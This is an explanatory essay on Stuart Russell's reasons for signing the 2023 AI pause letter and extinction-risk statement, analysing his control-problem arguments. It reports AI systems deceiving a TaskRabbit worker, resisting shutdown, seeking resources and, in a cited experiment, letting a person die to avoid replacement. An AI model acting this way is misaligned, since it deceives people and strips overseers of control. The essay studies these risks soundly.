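# Why Stuart Russell signed the 2023 AI pause letter and the extinction-risk statement

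## The two statements and the man who signed them

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). In the spring of 2023 he signed two public appeals about the dangers of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Statement on AI Risk*, the extinction statement, came out on 30 May and is a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

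### The technology behind the alarm

Both appeals came within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM). A language model describes how likely any string of words is. Russell (2023) explained the idea with pairs of words in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. "Happy birthday" is common and "happy under" is rare, so a program that has counted enough pairs can guess what comes after "happy". Models that look back only three words write passable grammar but wander off the subject. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described looked back about 3,000 words. Its network had 175 billion adjustable numbers, which OpenAI had tuned on several hundred billion words of text until the network predicted the next word well.

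Two more rounds of training turn such a predictor into a product. Paid workers first write sample conversations for it to imitate. Thousands of people then rank its possible answers, and the developer uses the rankings to train it towards the answers people prefer. Russell summarized this last stage in a CNN interview as "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!" The developer can inspect every number in the finished network and still be unable to explain how it arrives at an answer.

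OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the LLM behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. It was the benchmark for AI capability in the pause letter. Microsoft researchers who had spent weeks testing GPT-4 published a paper titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the tasks to which human intelligence applies. Russell told the Senate that AGI had been the field's stated goal from its earliest days. He left consciousness out of the definition because he worries about competence, as a chess player facing a stronger program would. He did not think GPT-4 was AGI. He told CNN that LLMs were probably one piece of the jigsaw, and that nobody yet knew what shape the piece was.

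### What the pause letter asks for

The letter's demand applies to "all AI labs", though the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that only a very small number of organisations could train anything stronger than GPT-4. Those organisations were to stop training such systems immediately. Other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQs, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy but did not give a figure.

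The letter's six-month pause is a minimum, with no date on which training may resume and no test that would end the pause. An earlier paragraph contains something closer to a condition, which is that developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with greater confidence required for more powerful systems. The letter does not specify how this condition relates to the six-month minimum.

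The signatories had two jobs in mind for the interval. Laboratories and independent experts would together write safety protocols for advanced AI, with outside experts auditing compliance, and the protocols were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal law. Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers on a much longer list:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
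- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption

The institute acknowledged in the FAQs that nobody could have done all that in half a year. It hoped the pause would get the companies talking to one another and prompt governments to act.

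The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to cover all the key actors. If the companies would not agree to it quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." The letter does not specify which governments should act, under what law, or for how long.

### What the extinction statement leaves out

The extinction statement is only 22 words long. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

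The extinction-risk statement proposes no remedy. It does not mention a pause, a regulator, a deadline or any company, and it does not estimate how likely extinction is or how soon it might happen. People who wanted a worldwide ban on AGI could sign it, as could people who were building AGI and thought more safety research would be enough.

The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence. A short preamble explains that the statement is meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts who hold that concern see how many others share it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, quoting its director, Dan Hendrycks, who called for guardrails, institutions and global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war. Signing the statement did not mean signing the press release.

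The extinction statement contained so little that it could attract people the pause letter had not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Two months later he signed the extinction statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
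|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Date | Page dated 22 March 2023; public release 29 March | 30 May 2023 |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; government moratorium if firms refuse | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority; no measure specified |
| Kinds of signer | AI researchers, technology executives, public figures, and anyone who filled in the web form | AI researchers, heads of the leading AI companies, specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons |
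| Signatures at launch | Hundreds | More than 350 |
| Signatures later | 31,810 (August 2026) | No running total on the center's page |

### Dates and head counts

Sources differ by a week on the pause letter's date. The institute's own page gives 22 March 2023, and Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary note by one of the institute's founders, was published on 22 March 2024 with the words "one year ago today". But the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported the letter on 29 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), a notice from the Quebec research institute that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded, also dates the signing to 29 March.

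The most likely explanation is that the page went up on 22 March for invited signatories and the public launch came a week later. According to the FAQs, the institute had circulated the letter under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. In any case, the dates on the institute's pages are a poor guide to release dates. Its page for an earlier open letter about AI research is dated 28 October 2015, but *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, had announced that letter on 11 January.

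The early leak also let pranksters add the names of people who had never signed, so the institute had to tighten its checks. By 31 March it was vouching for the names at the top of the list, and it counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. Aguirre gave a total above 30,000 a year later, and the counter stood at 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly all the signatures came in the first year.

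The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact. Its launch total is less certain, because the figure of more than 350 comes from a blog post, Digital Rosh's *Statement on AI Risk*, and the center's page now lists leading names without giving a total. The figure is not comparable with the pause letter's total, because that letter collected signatures through an open form.

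### Russell before 2023

Russell was born in Portsmouth in 1962. He studied physics at Oxford, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986 and then joined the Berkeley faculty. With Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which first appeared in 1995 and reached its fourth edition in 2020. His OECD profile, *Stuart Russell*, describes it as the standard text in the field, used at 1,500 universities in 135 countries. His research covers machine learning, reasoning under uncertainty and planning, and he also developed a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

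Russell has publicly warned about AI since at least May 2014, when he joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in calling for more research on its possible risks (University of Cambridge, 2014).

The open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* followed in January 2015. It grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute had held in Puerto Rico a few days before. When *AI Magazine* printed the letter later that year, the editors listed the earliest signatories in the order they had signed, with Russell first. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that the systems do what people want them to do, but did not ask anyone to stop anything. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, also signed. In 2023 Russell told the World Economic Forum's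 podcast that LeCun was calling people who talked as Russell did prophets of doom. In the same interview he recalled, with some pride, that a technology lobbying group had once given him, Hawking and Elon Musk a "Luddite of the Year" award.

In August 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder with an interest in catastrophic risks, funded its launch with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) listed among the center's topics inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want by watching what they do.

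The center studies what Russell calls the problem of control, the question of how people can permanently keep power over systems more capable than themselves. He explained the problem for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he argued that the field's usual method, giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it find the means, becomes dangerous as machines improve. He returned to the subject in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. He has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons.

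Russell's underlying worry predated ChatGPT. He had held it for about a decade when he signed the pause letter, but the remedy he supported had changed from more research in 2015 to a halt in training in 2023.

### His part in the two texts

Accounts conflict over how much of the pause letter is Russell's work. In the FAQs, published two days after the public launch, the institute wrote that its staff had composed the letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several non-profits, and that all other signatories first heard of it when asked to sign. Russell told CNN in May 2023, "I wasn't involved in writing the open letter". He then said what he thought its underlying concern was, which suggests that somebody else wrote it.

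Both accounts can be true if the institute's staff sought his views, or showed him a draft, and wrote the text themselves. That seems the most natural reading, though neither side has said what the consultation involved. It is safest to call him a signatory whom the organisers consulted, rather than an author. His ideas were in the letter either way, since it cites *Human Compatible* as one of twelve works offered as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

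The idea of a single-sentence extinction statement came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge. The Center for AI Safety lists Russell only as a signatory.

Russell had a formal tie to the Future of Life Institute. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) names him as a member of the institute's scientific advisory board, and a May 2023 copy of the encyclopedia entry *Future of Life Institute* still lists him as an adviser. Such entries can be out of date, so this is only fair evidence that he held the post when he signed. The institute had also funded his work. Its *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning* records a recommended grant of $342,727 for his project on teaching AI systems to infer what humans want. In 2017 he and the institute made *Slaughterbots*, a short film about assassination by drone. The institute's *Our people*, as it stood in November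 2026, does not list him on the board or staff, and it no longer lists an advisory board.

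## Why he signed the pause letter

Russell gave his reasons on 2 April 2023, four days after the letter's public launch, in a *Guardian* article titled *AI has much to offer humanity*. He wrote that he had signed in the hope that the letter would at least start a serious conversation among policymakers, companies and researchers about the safeguards AI needed. He did not expect it to stop anyone, or Microsoft's chief executive to ring the next day to say that the company was giving up. The Center for Human-Compatible AI summarised the article as saying that governments would have to step in if the big firms refused to see the risks.

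Russell judged the outcome by the same modest standard. The six months ended in September 2023, and he contributed a statement to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). In it he recalled a story he had made up, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it is coming and gets an out-of-office reply. He wrote that after the pause letter, humanity and its governments had returned to the office and read the email. He did not mention whether any laboratory had paused.

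### The argument in the *Guardian*

Russell was writing a newspaper column and did not number his steps. Set out as an argument, they come to roughly this:

1. GPT-4 is a powerful system, and its makers have already put it into use around the world.
2. Nobody knows how GPT-4 works or whether it has goals of its own, and that includes the people who built it.
3. Releasing a powerful system worldwide in that state of ignorance is irresponsible.
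4. The companies behind GPT-4 cannot report "sparks of AGI" in it and also expect to release it without restriction.
5. Through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, governments have already endorsed the principle that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks. It is up to the developer to show that a system meets that standard.
6. Therefore no developer should release a system like GPT-4 until it has shown convincingly that the risk is acceptable.

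The conclusion puts the burden of proof on the developer. Aircraft makers and drug companies already work under a similar rule, but software companies mostly do not.

Russell was less sure of GPT-4's power than the first premise suggests. He told CNN that he had mostly been sceptical of LLMs as a route to real intelligence, and that people can't help seeing a mind behind fluent prose. He pointed out that a sheet of paper isn't intelligent because it has a clever paragraph on it, and said nobody knew where an LLM falls between the sheet of paper and a human being. But the "sparks" paper had shaken him, because its authors included two members of the US National Academies and had spent more time with GPT-4 than almost anybody. In Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), he gave the example of asking for a mathematical proof in the form of a Shakespearean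 sonnet. He said the results go well beyond anything in the training data and are hard to explain as mixing and matching old conversations.

A system can do a lot of damage without being close to AGI. In an example Russell gave the World Economic Forum, somebody has an LLM read everything a person has posted online and then write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine. The system could do this for a million people in a morning. If it worked on one in ten, the operator could try another 50 million that afternoon.

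The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that nobody understands these systems. Russell had asked Sébastien Bubeck, the Microsoft researcher who was lead author of the "sparks" paper, whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was pursuing them. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea."

Bubeck was well placed to know whether GPT-4 had goals, so his ignorance is telling, but it isn't evidence that the model had them. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell gave a separate argument that it might. Developers train an LLM to imitate human writing, and people write for a purpose. A politician wants office, an academic wants to look authoritative, and someone in a chat room wants a date. A network with similar purposes would imitate such writing better, so training could well produce those purposes. Russell's example was Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot, which spent pages urging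 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife while Roose was trying to talk about baseball and garden rakes.

This is weak evidence at best. As Russell acknowledged, Roose had first invited the chatbot to express its dark side. A program built to continue a conversation might simply have continued in the same way. Russell accepted that there could be other explanations.

He also told the story of GPT-4 getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep machines out, by hiring a worker through TaskRabbit and pretending to have a visual impairment. In Russell's telling, GPT-4 worked out the scheme for itself. The Future of Life Institute wrote more carefully in its FAQs that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the worker. What the story proves depends a good deal on how much prompting GPT-4 needed.

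Russell's argument does not require that AI systems have goals, only that people do not understand how the systems work. The harder question is whether this ignorance makes releasing them irresponsible. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, because experience had shown what the drugs did to patients. Perhaps testing could also substitute for understanding in AI.

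Russell did not take up that comparison, but he explained why he thought the existing tests and training fell short. In Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), a radio interview from 7 April, he said that "good dog" and "bad dog" training was developers' only way of making an LLM behave. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 did 29% better than its predecessor on forbidden subjects such as suicide methods and chemical weapons. Russell thought this was far from good enough for a product with millions of users. A drug trial covers a known dose and a known disease, whereas users can ask a chatbot anything, so a good record on past conversations is a weaker guide to the next one. That seems right to me, but it supports much better testing as well as deeper understanding.

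The charge that the companies wanted to advertise the beginnings of AGI and still avoid restrictions is weaker. The phrase about sparks came from researchers at Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not opposed all restrictions. Russell told Science Friday that Altman had foreseen a time when governments might need to impose constraints. And a company that did contradict itself could resolve the contradiction by withdrawing the boast, then keep selling its product. The charge does rule out one defence, though, because a company that advertises the beginnings of AGI can hardly claim that its product is ordinary software and needs only ordinary rules.

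### What the OECD principles support

Russell used the OECD principles to argue that he was asking for nothing new. The most relevant principle calls for AI systems that "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". This sets a standard for how systems behave, but not who must prove that a system meets it or whether the proof must come before release. Another principle gives Russell some support by making the people who build and run AI systems accountable for the systems' proper functioning. But a company can be accountable for a product without having to prove anything before selling it.

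In the *Guardian*, Russell himself added the idea that developers bear the burden of proof. Five days later, he told Science Friday that the principles themselves "very explicitly" require developers to show that a system presents no undue risk before they deploy it, and that all the major governments had therefore arguably supported the letter already. Their wording does not support this. The principles are also not legally binding, and by the end of May Russell was telling CNN that principles "have no teeth until they're turned into regulation".

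In a footnote to the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute cited the same "unreasonable risk" wording as "ample legal precedent" for ensuring that systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. That is also a stretch, because the wording limits how dangerous a system may be, not how sure people must be that it is safe.

Russell's comparisons with other industries are the better support for his rule. Governments set speed limits and fine drivers who break them, rather than waiting for a driver to kill someone and leaving the family to sue. Russell told the World Economic Forum that nobody would accept the excuse if a nuclear plant's operator complained that it was hard to stop the plant exploding. He thought AI companies deserved no more sympathy when they complained that their systems were hard to control.

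Russell knew that requiring developers to prove their systems safe would be a severe rule. He told CNN that because nobody understood how LLMs worked, there was no way to show that they or their successors were safe. His requirement would therefore have kept every system like GPT-4 off the market until researchers made a breakthrough. He wrote in the *Guardian* that he accepted that developers might not be able to meet the standard.

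In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), Russell still wanted AI companies to prove that their systems were safe and benefited people. But he conceded that "safe" was hard to define for AI, and much easier to define for an aeroplane. A regulator could not apply his rule without a definition, and the definition matters more when the consequences of failing are stricter.

### Time for regulation to catch up

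In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell gave a second reason, which was that governments had not yet produced regulation for the powerful technology that developers had built. Technology was moving fast and governments move slowly, he said, so the world needed a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" to let regulation catch up. He also said that people who thought the letter would ban AI research had misunderstood it.

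The Forum broadcast the full interview in August 2023, but Russell had given it that spring, on the sidelines of a summit in San Francisco. On 30 May, Michaelsen (2023), in *What the letter demanding to pause AI experiments is really about*, recommended a video of him making the point. So Russell was giving this explanation well before the six months ran out.

The reason in the *Guardian*, that a developer has a duty to show its product is safe, would apply even if progress in AI were slow. The need to catch up, however, depends on the gap in speed, so it explains why someone might want to pause the technology instead of just passing a law. It also fits the letter better, because the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to use the pause to build new institutions.

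Russell also worried that it would soon be too late to regulate AI. He cited the biochemist Paul Berg, who helped organise the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. Looking back in 2008, Berg concluded that once commercial interests begin to dominate the conversation about a new technology, it is too late to regulate it. Russell told Science Friday that he expected AI systems posing a major control risk to arrive sooner than he had thought a few years earlier.

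Russell told the World Economic Forum that he was not ready to write down a full list of the new rules. He was confident, though, that AI systems should not impersonate human beings, and that companies should face penalties if systems they deploy give the public medical, legal or investment advice that an unlicensed person could not lawfully give. He predicted to CNN that countries would set up national agencies for AI, modelled on those for aviation and nuclear power, and coordinate them so that developers could not all move to the country with the laxest rules.

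A ban on impersonation is simple enough to pass quickly, but it would do little to establish whether the next model was safe to release. The agencies might be able to establish that, but they would take far longer to set up. The Future of Life Institute had already conceded that six months was too short for its own list of reforms. Russell's second reason therefore justifies a pause but not six months in particular, and it would also have justified an extension if regulation had failed to catch up by September.

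### The Chernobyl argument

At the end of the *Guardian* article, Russell wrote that the Chernobyl disaster had destroyed lives and had also decimated the global nuclear industry. He added that, as an AI researcher, he did not want to see his own field destroyed.

Russell made the case at greater length to the World Economic Forum. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, several countries banned nuclear power and some closed their existing plants. By his account, the number of new plants commissioned each year fell about tenfold. He said the way to destroy an industry is to leave it unregulated until it has a massive disaster. By this reasoning, people who want the benefits of AI should want rules for it, even rules that slow them down.

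Some of the fall in new nuclear plants after Chernobyl would have happened anyway. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, after costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had damaged the industry's reputation. Russell also said that the nuclear industry almost no longer exists, though it still produces roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

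A bigger difficulty is that nuclear power was regulated. Russell said later in the same interview that there had been regulation from the beginning and that almost all the industry's effort went into safety. Chernobyl happened anyway, because its designers had cut corners. It is therefore a poor example of what happens without rules, though it does show how a careless developer can ruin things for careful ones in other countries. Read that way, it supports common standards for everybody and the letter's demand that a pause include all the key actors. Russell thought AI was starting from a worse position, since most of the people developing it did not think about safety at all.

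He also saw a limit to the comparison with Chernobyl, because people could contain that disaster and learn from it. If they lost control of an AI system much more powerful than GPT-4, he said, they would not regain it.

An NZ Herald article, apparently from around 2019, already describes Russell's fear that it might take a Chernobyl-scale tragedy to alert people to the importance of controlling AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said the head of one AI company had told him that a disaster on that scale was the best case, because it would get governments to regulate, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* includes the same story. Russell did not name the executive, so the remark is hard to check. In 2023 Russell had argued that regulation could spare the industry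 a Chernobyl, whereas the executive expected regulation only after such a disaster.

### A halt to training or a condition on release

The pause letter's main demand was a six-month halt to *training*. In the *Guardian*, Russell described the basic idea of the moratorium as a rule against *releasing* a system until its developer had shown that it did not present an undue risk. That rule is a conditional ban, which lasts until the developer meets a stated safety condition, whereas the letter's halt is close to a timed pause, which ends on a date.

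The letter and Russell's rule would have treated GPT-4 and its successors differently. GPT-4 was already on the market when the letter came out, and the letter would have let OpenAI keep selling it, and other companies keep building it into their products, without proof that it was safe. Under Russell's rule, OpenAI should not have released it. The letter would also have stopped OpenAI from training a more powerful model in April 2023, while Russell's rule would have let the company start immediately, provided that it did not release the model until it could show that the model was safe.

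The difference also matters for the harms Russell cited to explain his signature. On Science Friday, his first example was a Belgian man who had reportedly taken his own life after a relationship with a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute, apparently writing about the same case, called the chatbot a "GPT clone". A halt to training above the level of GPT-4 would not have affected a weaker system already in use, but a condition on release might have, if it covered systems of that size.

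Russell's emphasis on release was deliberate. He told Science Friday that "the real reason" for the moratorium was to have developers take sensible precautions before deploying a system to millions of people. In the letter, the signatories quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review "before starting to train future systems", and they replied, "That point is now." When Russell retold this on the radio, he shifted the focus from training to release, saying Altman had spoken of a point at which governments might block the release of further systems until they met safety standards. Business Today then reported that the experts had called for a pause in the *deployment* of large language models.

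He was not entirely consistent, though. He spoke to the World Economic Forum of pausing both development and release, which is closer to the letter. But the letter does partly support his reading, since the signatories accept that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident about the effects. Russell seems to have treated that principle as the letter's main point and the six months as a way to achieve it. He was free to read it that way, since the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely.

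His preferred rule, a condition on release, protects the public from a faulty product, but it protects no one from a system that becomes dangerous during training or while its developer is using it internally. That gap matters a great deal for Russell's larger concern, which was losing control of AI for good. So he wanted an earlier check for AGI. He told the World Economic Forum that companies should not be *developing* it unless they already had a way to keep control of it. His position in 2023 makes most sense as two conditions, one on releasing systems like GPT-4 and a stricter one on building AGI at all. Neither condition has an end date, and neither matches the letter's main demand.

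The Future of Life Institute's own proposals later moved closer to his. By September 2023 the institute was recommending that developers get licences to deploy powerful AI systems only if they proved the systems were safe, secure and ethical. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This time the demand itself included a condition, that the prohibition should last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. Even so, Russell played down the prohibition. In the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, he called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures.

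## Why he signed the extinction statement

Russell explained many times why he signed the pause letter, but no similar explanation of the extinction statement has turned up from May or June 2023. One may exist, since he was giving two or three interviews a week. In a long conversation that CNN published on 31 May, the day after the statement came out, he mentioned the pause letter but not the statement. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023), his account of the Berkeley center's year, does not mention the statement either. The report is dated 31 May but describes a mid-June workshop as already over, so there was time to add it.

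Russell came closest to explaining why he had signed when he testified to the Senate on 25 July, in testimony the center published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He quoted the statement in full and pointed out that he and the day's other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, had all signed it. He had just told his story about the aliens' email, and he offered the statement as an example of humanity finally reading the message. So he valued the statement at least partly as a sign that his colleagues were taking the danger seriously. Showing this was also one of the Center for AI Safety's aims in publishing it.

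He did not tell the senators why he had signed, so his reasons have to be inferred, mostly from the argument he made to them that day.

### Keeping power over something more powerful

Russell's argument starts from the control problem. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and Russell told Handelsblatt that if people build systems more powerful than themselves that they cannot control, they will have as little say over their own existence as chimpanzees have now. In the summary of his testimony, he wrote that achieving AGI without knowing how to control it would bring catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction".

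He wants people to keep that power forever, which is a very demanding condition. Suppose, for illustration, that a method of control has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Russell uses the AI field's definition of intelligence to explain why a machine might do something its makers had not intended. Under that definition, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app. A more intelligent machine is therefore better at achieving whatever objective it has, including a badly specified one. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food. His everyday example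 was social media recommender systems.

People can switch off a weak machine and correct its objective, but that may not work with a very capable one. A machine that is off cannot achieve its objective, so preventing people from switching it off helps with almost any goal, as does acquiring money or computing power. Russell told the senators that more intelligent systems could forestall human interference, gather resources and deceive people to achieve the objective they were given. None of this requires malice or a robot body. AI systems could already send email, buy services such as DNA synthesis and hire people. Yann LeCun, among others, rejects the idea that machines would seek power in this way.

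Russell's proposed solution, in a 2022 essay for *Daedalus*, was to build machines that are uncertain about the true objective. He argued that this uncertainty would make them more controllable and deferential. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a machine has a plan that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to its owner.

- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.
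- If it shuts down, the value is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the owner will approve the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad.

In this model, a machine built to benefit its owner will leave the off switch alone as long as the owner judges correctly and the machine remains uncertain about what the owner wants. If it becomes confident that it knows, rightly or wrongly, it gains nothing by asking.

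Russell told CNN that work on this alternative approach had moved slowly and that researchers would have to redevelop AI on a different foundation. He cited estimates that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on it, while tens of billions of dollars went into the old approach. So when he signed the statement, he was asking for priority for a problem that his own research had not solved.

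The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing control to extinction. Badly specified objectives cause failures of every size, and most of them kill nobody. In his testimony, Russell referred to a literature of scenarios but did not work through one. He told CNN that a capable machine with the wrong objective would be like an opponent playing chess against humanity, and computers now beat people at chess.

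Russell's research group showed that an average player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by using an odd but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. Russell cited this as evidence that apparently superhuman systems are unreliable. It also suggests that people may be able to exploit a weakness in a more capable opponent, but that is only mildly reassuring. The researchers found the weakness by training another program to search for it over as many games as they needed, and people might get only one attempt against a system that had escaped their control.

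### Goals that nobody wrote down

Russell told the senators that LLMs posed a worse problem than King Midas's wish, because Midas knew what he had asked for, while nobody knows what an LLM's objectives are. He repeated the argument he had made to the World Economic Forum, that training by imitation might give LLMs human goals, and added a detail about how such goals would work. A model trained on several languages learns a separate mode for each, even when the training text mixes them together. Russell thought it reasonable to expect modes for purposes too, such as selling something or winning an argument. Something in the conversation would switch a mode on, and the model would then choose words that served that purpose.

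These goals can conflict. Russell gave the example of an LLM that tries to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. He thought it might be fine for an LLM to pursue people's goals on their behalf, but that almost any personal goal, such as finding a marriage partner or becoming rich and powerful, would be a problem if a machine pursued it for itself.

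This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about King Midas, in which the danger comes from a machine that pursues one objective persistently, despite every obstacle. A collection of contradictory modes, each lasting as long as a conversation, could do a lot of harm to individual users and to public opinion, but it is hard to see it carrying out a long plan against humanity. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he was "not too concerned" about GPT-4 going rogue, because current models found long-term planning difficult. The two arguments describe the same danger only if developers train a network with acquired human goals to pursue objectives over long periods, as many of them were trying to do.

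By the end of 2025 Russell thought he had better evidence. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said in a deposition that December for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there was qualitative evidence that AI systems put their own existence above people's and would let people die rather than be switched off. PC Gamer guessed that he was referring in part to an Anthropic experiment in which models let a person die in a contrived scenario. If so, his wording was too strong. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the experiment shows that models can behave this way, but not that they usually do.

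### Turing's warning and Rutherford's mistake

Russell also told the senators how old the worry was. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell presented this as Turing's answer to the control problem and complained that the field had largely ignored it.

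Turing predicted that the machines would take over, but in the lines Russell quoted he didn't explain how. His prediction is useful mainly for countering the suspicion that somebody invented the danger to sell chatbots.

Russell's worry also has a long history. In a *Boston Globe* article from two weeks before the statement, excerpted in AllSides' *How can humans maintain control over AI* (2023), he recalled that the first edition of his textbook had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. He told Handelsblatt that at the time he thought dangerous systems were very far off and that researchers would find ways to prevent the risks once they became visible. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. There was still no real roadmap to AGI, but he could see that one might be taking shape, and he began to work on control.

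The most important story in the testimony is about nuclear physics. At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, somebody asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, whether people might unlock the atom's energy in 25 or 30 years. Rutherford said anyone who looked for a source of power in atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning the physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

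Russell concluded that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity, especially when so much money and talent is going into a problem. He wrote that it is far better to prepare early and have time to spare than to prepare too late.

One well-chosen story can't establish how often experts are wrong in this direction, and AI's history includes errors in the opposite direction. Russell told CNN that expert systems, programs built on specialists' knowledge, attracted many start-ups and much investment in the mid-1980s before the technology proved too fragile for many of its uses. Even Szilard did not yet know, at the time of his walk, which element would sustain a chain reaction, and the first atomic bombs came 12 years later.

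But Russell needed only to show that an eminent scientist's confidence is a poor reason not to prepare, and the story supports that well enough. He didn't need to show that AGI was close.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Russell's advice to prepare early depends on comparing the harm from two mistakes. Economists would usually do this by calculating expected losses, but he did not do so in his testimony and gave the senators no probability. All the numbers here are invented.

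Suppose that over the next 30 years there is a 20% chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million people, and a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- pandemic: 0.20 × 50 million = 10 million
- extinction from AI: 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

Extinction is one-twentieth as likely as the pandemic, but its expected loss is eight times as large. The expected losses would be equal if the chance of extinction were 0.125%, or one in 800. So a person could be 99.8% sure that AI will not wipe out humanity and still have good reason to list that risk alongside pandemics.

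The calculation can mislead because nobody has the data to tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.01% chance. At 0.01%, the expected loss falls to 800,000 lives, less than a tenth of the pandemic's. The size of a risk is also a poor guide to priority if nobody knows how to reduce it. Suppose a billion dollars spent on vaccines and surveillance would halve the pandemic risk, while a billion spent on AI safety would reduce the extinction risk by only 2%. The pandemic spending would then save 5 million expected lives and the AI safety spending 1.6 million.

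Very large stakes cause a worse problem. If we count the ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. By that reasoning, almost any frightening story that nobody can refute becomes a global priority. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and the usual defence is to ask for some positive evidence of the risk before doing the multiplication. Russell tries to supply that evidence with his arguments about objectives and control.

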